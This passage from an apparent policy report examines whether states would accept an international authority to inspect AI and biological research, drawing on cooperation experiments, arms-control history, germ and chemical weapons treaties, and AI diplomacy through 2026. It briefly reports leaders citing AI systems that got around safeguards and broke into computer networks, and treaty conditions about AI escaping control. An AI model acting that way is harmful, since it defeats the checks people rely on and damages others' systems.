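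In both fields, states are easier to persuade when inspections look for accident risks. A government gains no military advantage from a safety fault, so it has little reason to hide one from inspectors. Under this theory, states are unlikely to give a research authority consent for everything at once, but they might accept safety inspections and some limits on the largest AI projects.

An international agency might make more agreements possible by telling each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets, if both sides trust the agency to report violations and reveal nothing else. After what happened in Iraq, governments have good reason to doubt that an agency would keep their secrets.

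### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

The argument so far has assumed that both sides want a deal. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) notes that much of the debate on arms control concerns how rivals can prove compliance without exposing themselves to spies, then asks why they negotiate in the first place. One obvious reason is fear of a shared disaster, and economists have tested how much that fear explains.

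Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and another €20 that could cover losses but not buy chips. A student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each group member 5 cents, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

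When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached it. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and on average they contributed fewer than 80 chips.

Each student's incentives explain the collapse. If a group has exactly the 150 chips it needs, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, holding back one chip raises the risk of that loss by only one percentage point, which costs the student 15 cents on average. With the 5-cent payment also lost, the student gives up 20 cents to save €1, and everyone in the group can make the same calculation.

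The calculation also shows how much uncertainty a group should be able to tolerate. Players no longer gain by holding back when the range is narrower than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by comparing five ranges, with ten groups of ten players for each.

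| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break came between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The first and last rows have the same settings and results as the 2012 experiment, so only the three rows between them are new evidence.

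Governments may learn more about a danger as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They played in groups of six over ten rounds, each starting with $40, and would lose 90 per cent of their remaining money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups were told at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then received a warning in the sixth round that narrowed the range. A warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A vaguer warning, which narrowed it to between $84 and $156, did not.

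### From students to governments

The experiments show that changing one rule, with everything else the same, made cooperation fail. They cannot show how likely the United States and China are to agree, because the players were students with only a few euros at stake. The students also had the same information and equal resources, and they could not punish one another. Governments differ in power, bargain for years and can impose sanctions, which gives them more tools for reaching agreement but also more to disagree about.

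A larger potential loss also allows cooperation under greater uncertainty. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, students who stood to lose €150 each could have sustained cooperation with the threshold uncertain across a range of about 158 chips, enough to cover the widest version of the game. Similarly, the prospect of a catastrophe that killed millions might persuade governments to cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. But if the students thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the danger was real, their expected loss would fall back to €15, and they could tolerate much less uncertainty about the threshold. The present position in AI is close to this, because governments disagree about whether a catastrophic threshold exists as well as where it lies.

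A treaty can set a precise threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, but crossing it would not automatically cause a disaster, so governments would have to punish countries that crossed it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. If the loss of trade exceeds the gain from staying out, each country wants to join as long as others do.

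Monitoring research is harder than the students' game in one way. A generous player could make up for a mean one by buying extra chips, but the weakest-link problem means that states that accept inspection cannot make up for one that refuses.

### A way out

Governments also want to know how they could leave a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when a treaty limiting AI should relax its rules and how a member could withdraw. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects. Finke argues that they will therefore prefer a treaty with a plausible exit, and would be more likely to break the rules of a treaty without one.

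Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke's main concern is a country outside the treaty that suddenly begins to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that saw one going up elsewhere could leave in time to respond.

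The same clause would weaken the authority. A member could train its engineers and plan its data centres while obeying the limits, then give notice. Its rivals would know from the start that they would have only four months to react, so they would make preparations of their own. The treaty would then lose part of its benefit, which is that nobody has to race.

Open withdrawal is still less dangerous than secret cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host that expels inspectors before it starts to arm immediately warns its rival. The warning is useful only if the rival can act on it, so the right length of notice depends on how quickly others can respond. The 1922 naval treaty required two years' notice, which suited battleships.

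Some governments have used exit clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year. These clauses become important only when someone checks compliance. No state has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors, so a government can break it without leaving, as the Soviet Union did.

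Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Wider membership would therefore allow a stricter treaty, but many countries will join only if they can withdraw.

### Restricting sovereignty itself

A more radical answer is to take away a state's right to refuse when its refusal endangers everyone. Supporters argue that better science, money and incentives can help governments that are ignorant, poor or reluctant, but do nothing about one that refuses outright. In 2007, for example, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization, although it had one of the worst outbreaks in the world.

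Indonesia's reasons weaken this example. Its government complained that foreign companies would turn the samples into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In response, WHO's members agreed in 2011 to link the sharing of flu viruses to a share of the resulting vaccines and other benefits. The agreement secured cooperation that WHO probably could not have obtained by ordering it.

The United States and China agreed to the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes because they gained from trade. Advocates of restricting sovereignty also cite this system, because its judges have often ruled against both countries. When Washington became unhappy with the rulings, it blocked the appointment of new judges, and in 2019 the appeals body stopped working.

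Compulsion would therefore fall mainly on weaker countries. Some advocates accept this because they think stopping some dangerous projects is better than stopping none. They could be right about pathogen research in a small country, though the unfairness would make other governments less willing to cooperate. Compulsion would do little about frontier AI in the United States and China.

### Public support and ratification

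Popular pressure might change a government's mind. Finke considers public support for limiting AI development plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that there is little data for most countries. People who support limits may still object to foreign inspectors enforcing them, such as Chinese officials visiting an American data centre.

Even strong public support may not get a treaty ratified. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls showed that a large majority of Americans favoured it. Few voters were likely to choose a senator on that issue, and opponents needed just over a third of the votes to block it. Public opinion probably has more influence on whether a president opens negotiations than on the last few Senate votes.

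### How to test the theory

Trial inspections could show whether secrecy is the real obstacle. American and Chinese engineers could set up a data centre with no valuable models in it. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run from the inspectors, while another, posing as inspectors, would try to steal a dummy model and learn what else the chips were doing. The results would give rough estimates of the chance of detection and of how much inspections reveal, the two quantities in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Governments could run a similar trial in a laboratory stocked with harmless microbes.

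Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI would look justified if no inspection method could detect a hidden training run without exposing the model. If a method could reliably do this and a government still refused to use it, the need to protect secrets would no longer be a convincing explanation. The government would more likely doubt the danger, expect to win the race or want to keep the option of cheating.

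## What governments have agreed and refused in negotiations

In 1946 the American government proposed a world authority that would control uranium mines, run the most dangerous nuclear plants and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic bombs. No government has since proposed anything as close to a global authority over research. Later negotiations on biological weapons, chemical weapons, pandemics and AI involved much smaller demands on states, and only the chemical weapons talks produced a treaty with inspectors.

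### The atomic plan of 1946

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on the control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants to help prepare an American position. They were led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, and included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their report, published in March, became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

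The consultants first considered, and rejected, a plan in which governments would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check on them. A civil nuclear industry needs the same mines and many of the same plants as a bomb programme, so inspectors would have had to work out what each government intended. Inspection would have taken a very large staff, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work. Inspectors who did no research would also soon have known less than the people they were watching.

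The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority do all the dangerous work. Governments could still use radioactive isotopes in medicine or run small research reactors under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because if only the authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, whatever the ore was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would know, and they would have plants on their own territory.

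The weak point was the distinction between safe and dangerous work. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by adding isotopes that would make it very hard to use in a bomb, so that countries could run larger reactors safely. Other scientists soon warned that this gave less protection than the report implied.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN commission in June. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a very different plan.

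| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| Research on atomic explosives | Only the authority does it | Only the authority does it | No international control |
| Violations | Other countries get a warning and decide what to do | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each government punishes offenders under its own laws |
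| American bombs | The United States gives up its monopoly in stages | The United States disposes of them once controls work | Every owner destroys its bombs within three months |

Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Gromyko refused to give up the veto. Only Poland, among the commission's twelve members, could be expected to side with Moscow, so under majority rule the Soviet Union's rivals could have outvoted it. Acheson thought Baruch's clause was useless because, if a great power started building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and a voting rule would not make that decision easier.

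The quarrel over the order of events was harder to settle because each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its uranium deposits while the United States still had bombs, and would have given Washington a large say in when the controls were good enough for it to give up those bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed on inspections.

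On 30 December 1946 ten members of the commission endorsed a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko told the Security Council the following March that unlimited inspection would interfere in countries' internal affairs. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants, which governments would continue to own. Western governments rightly thought this too weak to find a secret plant, but it resembled the system that the IAEA later applied to most of the world. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next August.

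A better offer might not have changed the outcome. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the commission's vote. The US Congress passed a law in the summer of 1946 that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, so the Senate might well have rejected a treaty that required sharing those secrets with an international body.

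The episode also weakens the hope that a disaster would bring governments together. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was an extremely clear warning. It inspired the most ambitious plan in arms control history, but it also showed every government how valuable the weapon was.

### Germ weapons: a ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in the late 1960s. Its 1969 draft would have banned research aimed at producing them and let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used them. The text that American and Soviet negotiators settled in 1971 had neither provision. Research on a weapon looks much like research on a vaccine, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, considered them of little military use, and was willing to ban them without checking compliance.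 Under the resulting Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a government that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

After the Cold War, evidence of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded the parties to reconsider verification. Government experts spent two years assessing possible measures, including their effects on scientific research and industry. A working paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) recorded general support for a follow-up group, and negotiations on a binding protocol began the next year.

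Negotiations in the BWC Ad Hoc Group moved slowly. A draft text (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) would have required each country to declare relevant activities to a new organisation within 60 days, but negotiators had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around the number 60, the organisation and even the word "verification". A later draft from the group gave the organisation a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat, much like the chemical weapons agency.

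By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text without the brackets that mark disputed wording. Under this text, governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their maximum-containment laboratories and certain other sites. Inspectors would visit a random selection of these and could investigate a suspected violation at short notice.

The United States rejected the draft protocol that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that it would not improve anyone's ability to catch cheats, because a violator could hide a small laboratory or pass off weapons work as medicine. He also said that inspections would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials feared that inspectors at biodefence laboratories would learn which diseases the country could not defend against, and that those at drug companies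 would learn manufacturing methods. They also worried that the protocol would weaken controls on exports to hostile states.

Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, the same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, because an inspection of dual-use work can reveal a great deal while proving little about compliance. The US government also had particular secrets to protect. That September the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon was planning to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the existing vaccine. Officials said both projects were defensive and therefore legal. An inspector would have had trouble telling whether that was true, and a rival government would not have taken Washington's word for it.

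Because the United States refused the protocol, other governments never had to reveal whether they would have signed it. Several developing countries wanted it to loosen export controls, and Russia wanted definitions and quantity limits that Western governments thought would make cheating easier. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

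### The American offer and the talks in Geneva

In December 2022 the parties to the BWC agreed by consensus to create a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification on its agenda. The US government said in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* that the outcome lacked some improvements it had wanted but was a step forward. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later told a United Nations meeting that the conference had broken a 21-year deadlock.

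More surprisingly, President Trump offered in a September 2025 speech to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in the same speech he blamed the covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and said that many countries were continuing extremely risky work on man-made pathogens. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other governments to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) was harsher, noting that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance.

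So far the harsher view looks right. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration, according to a Washington Post article summarised in UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026). At times under Trump it has had nobody working on the subject full-time. By August 2026 it relied on a handful of people, including a part-time employee of RAND and an Air Force physician. An AI system could help inspectors compare declarations with publications, purchases and satellite images, but governments would still have to agree to supply the data, and someone would have to visit any site the software flagged.

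In Geneva that month, American diplomats questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They also opposed letting the European Union, which is not a party to the convention, pay into a fund to help poorer members. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own without EU money. The Americans also would not accept a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists. China had originally wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines, and said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

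Most delegations broadly supported the draft report. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors in earlier sessions. Russia wants members to consider its proposal for declarations of military laboratories abroad, which is aimed at the United States. In April 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States of running a secretive network of more than 300 laboratories in breach of the convention. He offered no documentary evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). The accusation is a good argument for inspectors, who could check it, but Russia has used such claims mostly to embarrass Washington.

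The oldest dispute is over trade in biological materials and technology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to them and states that want to keep their right to refuse exports. A research authority would face the same dispute, because countries that accept limits on their laboratories usually expect something in return.

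The BWC Working Group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. Its chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, prepared the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for that December's session, but members did not agree on it. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in private meetings. That figure overstates their progress, because the remaining passages include the hardest ones and no government is bound by any paragraph until all governments accept the whole report. Bencini warned that without an agreement the process risked "imploding". The final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

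Even if the negotiations succeeded completely, members would get a panel to advise on new science, a body to arrange technical assistance, and another working group, open to all parties, to discuss verification, but no inspectorate. Governments rejected a finished protocol 25 years ago and are now negotiating the agenda for talks about a new one. In August the Dutch diplomat leading the talks on verification proposed that the new group consider prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery, according to a United Nations transcript.

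### Why chemical weapons were different

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* puts its membership at 193 states. Its history begins in April 1984, when George H. W. Bush, then US vice-president, presented a draft treaty under which inspectors could go almost anywhere at short notice, with no right of refusal. The United States may not have expected anyone to accept it. Soviet officials had long regarded such inspections as legalised spying, but in August 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, they accepted the principle.

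The American government then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at its own secret sites, much as it did in the missile talks of the same period. By 1991 it was asking for weaker rules. The compromise was managed access, which lets the host cover equipment, lock away papers and limit where inspectors go, provided it makes a reasonable effort to answer their question. A host can keep inspectors out of a suspected site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Three-quarters of the executive council can cancel a challenge inspection within 12 hours of the request.

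Governments accepted this much partly because neither superpower needed chemical weapons any more. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s had also shown what could happen if the weapons spread.

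Chemical weapons inspectors also had something to measure, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making it takes large amounts of particular ingredients that a factory has to buy. Germs multiply, so a government can destroy its stock, keep one vial and grow a new supply later. An inspector therefore learns much less from finding little or nothing in a biological laboratory than from finding empty tanks at a chemical plant.

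The American chemical industry's trade association also helped design the inspections, and governments held trial visits at working factories to learn what could go wrong. Companies had a financial reason to cooperate, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The association warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. Drug companies saw no comparable benefit in the BWC protocol, and they had more valuable secrets in their production methods.

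The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect, but insisted that samples inspectors collected in the United States stay there. The US law implementing the treaty allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Such exceptions weaken the treaty, especially if other countries copy them, but the United States might not have ratified it without them.

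Of the exceptions in the most successful inspection treaty, the one for small laboratories is the most relevant to a research authority, because these are the sites that matter most in biology. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research or medicine doesn't have to declare the work or admit inspectors. That makes sense for nerve agents, since 100 grams is far too little for a battlefield, but it would make no sense for smallpox.

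The treaty is a better precedent for large AI data centres, whose equipment inspectors can count. But both superpowers were willing to give up nerve gas when they agreed to inspections, and neither the United States nor China is willing to give up frontier AI.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments had another chance to accept outside scrutiny after Covid-19. In May 2021 an independent panel set up by WHO recommended giving the agency the power to investigate dangerous outbreaks in any country. WHO's experts would get standing visas, samples of the pathogen and access to sites at short notice. If WHO had already had these powers, investigators might have reached Wuhan within days, though the powers would have fallen well short of licensing research.

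The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of talks. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. The agreement gives inspectors no right of entry. It states that WHO's staff have no authority to direct national laws or to order travel bans, vaccinations or lockdowns. Many governments wanted that reassurance because opponents had claimed for years that the agreement would give WHO power over their citizens.

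Governments cannot sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data on dangerous microbes. In return, participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Developing countries want firm contracts that secure these benefits. Richer countries with large drug industries want looser terms, which they think would keep companies involved and research moving.

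Negotiators were due to finish the annex in May 2026 but ran out of time. They asked for an extension to May 2027, with the option of finishing sooner at a special session in 2026, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. A seventh round in July ended without agreement, as BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) reported. An eighth ended on 18 September with the annex still unfinished, though WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) describes the talks as advancing. Once the agreement opens for signature, it will need 60 ratifications to take effect.

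The delay is weak evidence about inspections, because governments had already left them out. It is more relevant to plans to win consent by sharing benefits, which Belfield proposes for AI and the Maryland group proposed for biology. Such plans require negotiators to agree on who owes what to whom, and that has taken longer than expected even after a recent pandemic.

### What governments have agreed on AI

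In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to summarise evidence on AI, and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can report on the science but cannot tell governments what to do, and its work excludes military AI. Despite these limits, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 voted in favour.

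That same month, the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed a voluntary declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated there that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The American government will apparently accept general principles that it can interpret for itself, but not a permanent body that might take independent positions.

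China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share technology and help developing countries build their own AI. That would suit China's interest in winning customers and allies abroad, but it would not require Chinese laboratories to admit inspectors. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that China would support an authority to monitor research.

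The leaders of Norway and Finland came closer to proposing a global authority in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September 2026. The call cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real computer networks. It asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

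Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the call, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). News reports often said that 22 countries had signed, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China did not sign, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"* also noted the absence of Britain, France, Italy and Poland. The call remains open to other leaders.

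Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as reported in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the Norwegian and Finnish leaders did not ask for it to have the power to license or halt research, and they did not call for a slowdown. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, told Politico he would prefer the institution to be within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea over its location alone (relayed in Enikos' *AI*). Støre hoped the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take up the idea.

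In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticized the leaders' focus on a world agreement. He argued that it would take years, while the European Union and the United States could already use existing laws to punish the companies and their executives. He is right that an agreement would be slow, but existing law mostly deals with harm after it happens, and a European fine does not affect a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

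Four days after the call, the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. They agreed to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong, but neither promised to limit its research or let the other check on it. Their consent matters most, though, so a modest agreement between them may be worth more than a stronger statement from 20 countries that have no frontier laboratories.

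Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an international agreement against AI-made biological weapons as disconnected from reality. An agreement with inspectors does seem unlikely, but an agreement to share warnings about such weapons would be much like what the United States and China accepted a few weeks later.

### Autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have discussed one use of AI, weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations on these weapons, with the support of 163 states. The following month those states failed to get a negotiating mandate at a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus.

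The conference agreed only that experts should "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States had wanted five years. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, and that Russia used the consensus rule to paralyse much of the conference's other work. Meyer, the Brazilian diplomat who also chairs the germ weapons talks, had joined six other countries in proposing immediate negotiations, and said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

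The dispute was about the rules themselves, and the negotiations had not yet reached the question of how to check compliance. The military powers want the freedom to build these weapons, and better inspection methods would not change their minds. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore explains little of this refusal. For the same reason, solving the technical problem of inspecting AI would remove only one of the obstacles to a research authority.

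### How much the record can tell us

Across these negotiations, governments were much more willing to ban a weapon than to let anyone check compliance, and they accepted wide-ranging inspections only for a weapon that the most powerful of them were willing to give up. None of the treaties gave an international body the power to license research. Britain proposed a clause on weapons research in 1969, but it was left out of the final text of the biological weapons treaty. The chemical weapons treaty exempts most small laboratories.

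Governments have changed their positions on inspections. The Soviet Union rejected them in 1946 and accepted them in 1987. The United States proposed very intrusive inspections in 1946 and 1984, then backed away when it had to consider being inspected itself. These reversals suggest that no country opposes inspection in principle. They are also a reason to be cautious about a bold offer until the government making it has considered what it would have to reveal.

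Critics sometimes blame the consensus rule too much for failed negotiations. The rule allowed Russia to block a mandate on autonomous weapons, but negotiators wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same rule. Consensus is slow but workable when the powerful states want an agreement. If they don't, the majority can adopt a treaty by vote in another forum. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a ban on nuclear weapons this way, though no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

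These cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and they are not independent of one another. The same rivals took part in most of them, and much of the BWC protocol came from the chemical treaty. Nearly all concern weapons, where secrecy matters most, so they may make governments look more stubborn than they would be about accidents in civilian laboratories. They may also make governments look more willing to agree than they are, because diplomats seldom propose what they expect everyone to reject. Nobody has asked states in negotiations to license all dangerous biology through a world body, so the lack of a recorded refusal is no sign that they would agree.

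A government's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones. American officials said in 2001 that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats, but did not offer a stronger one. Gromyko defended Soviet sovereignty while Stalin was building a bomb. The record is therefore a better guide to what governments will sign than to why they refuse. It also contains no case in which the leading powers all believed that a line of research endangered them as much as it did their rivals. The atomic scientists of 1946 believed something close to that about an arms race, but could not persuade the governments they worked for.

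## Who would pay

A research authority that watched only the most dangerous laboratories and the largest data centres would be cheap by the standards of government spending. But after ratifying the treaty, members would have to keep paying inspectors' salaries every month, including in years when the largest contributor had a new government or a quarrel with the others. Such reliable payment is much harder to expect after 2026, when the UN nearly ran out of cash and the chemical weapons inspectors prepared to suspend operations for lack of money.

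### What monitoring would cost

Steinbruner and colleagues thought an authority confined to research oversight might need hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and one that also fought the most destructive infectious diseases could need billions. These are order-of-magnitude estimates in 2007 dollars. American prices have risen by more than half since then, so $300 million would now be nearly $500 million.

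Nuclear inspections provide a rough check. In 2024 the IAEA's inspectors made over 3,000 visits to more than 1,300 nuclear sites. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026. That comes to about €130,000 per site per year, including laboratories, cameras and analysis. If the rest of the world had as many relevant laboratories as the 310 in the Maryland group's American survey, inspecting all 620 at the nuclear rate would cost about €80 million a year.

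The comparison is loose because a biologist would have to read notebooks and judge experiments, while a nuclear inspector can count fuel rods and check seals. The authority would also pay for expert reviewers and continuous filming at the worst sites. Still, the Maryland estimate leaves room for these costs and is unlikely to be ten times too low.

A similar calculation for AI requires invented numbers. Suppose an authority assigned ten inspectors to each of 100 large data centres, and each inspector cost $250,000 a year with travel and support. They would cost $250 million a year in total, a small fraction of what one of the largest data centres costs to build. An authority covering both fields might therefore need about $500 million a year, if it monitored only a short list of sites.

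Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would cost more than 2,000 times as much, because it would monitor everyone. He supposes that the annual cost of monitoring one person might fall to about $140, and calculates that monitoring everyone would then take less than 1 per cent of world output. When he published in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been nearly $1.1 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), slightly more than he claimed. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world output was roughly $137 trillion and the share was 0.8 per cent.

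By 2026 the population was about 8.3 billion, which would bring the bill to nearly $1.2 trillion. That is just under 1 per cent of world output at market rates, and little more than half of 1 per cent at purchasing power parity. Market rates better reflect the cost of cameras and computer chips, which sell at world prices, while purchasing power parity better reflects the wages of local officers. Bostrom's percentage is about right on either measure.

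The $140 figure is the weaker part because it is an assumption about future prices. It would provide $140,000 a year per thousand people to buy and replace their tags, transmit and store the recordings, run the software and keep officers on duty day and night. In the poorest countries, where average income is below $1,000 a year, $140 would be more than a seventh of that income, so richer countries would have to pay to watch those countries' citizens.

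The existing agencies are tiny by comparison. The figures for the test-ban organisation and the BWC's support unit are approximate.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, whole agency | €442 million (2026) | About 2,500 |
| IAEA, nuclear verification only | €171 million of the above | Included above |
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | €83 million (2026) | About 500 |
| CTBTO (nuclear tests) | About $130 million | About 300 |
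| BWC support unit | About $2 million, including meetings | 4 |

Together they cost about $700 million a year, less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of world output. Governments could double that with almost no effect on their budgets.

### Why the agencies stay small

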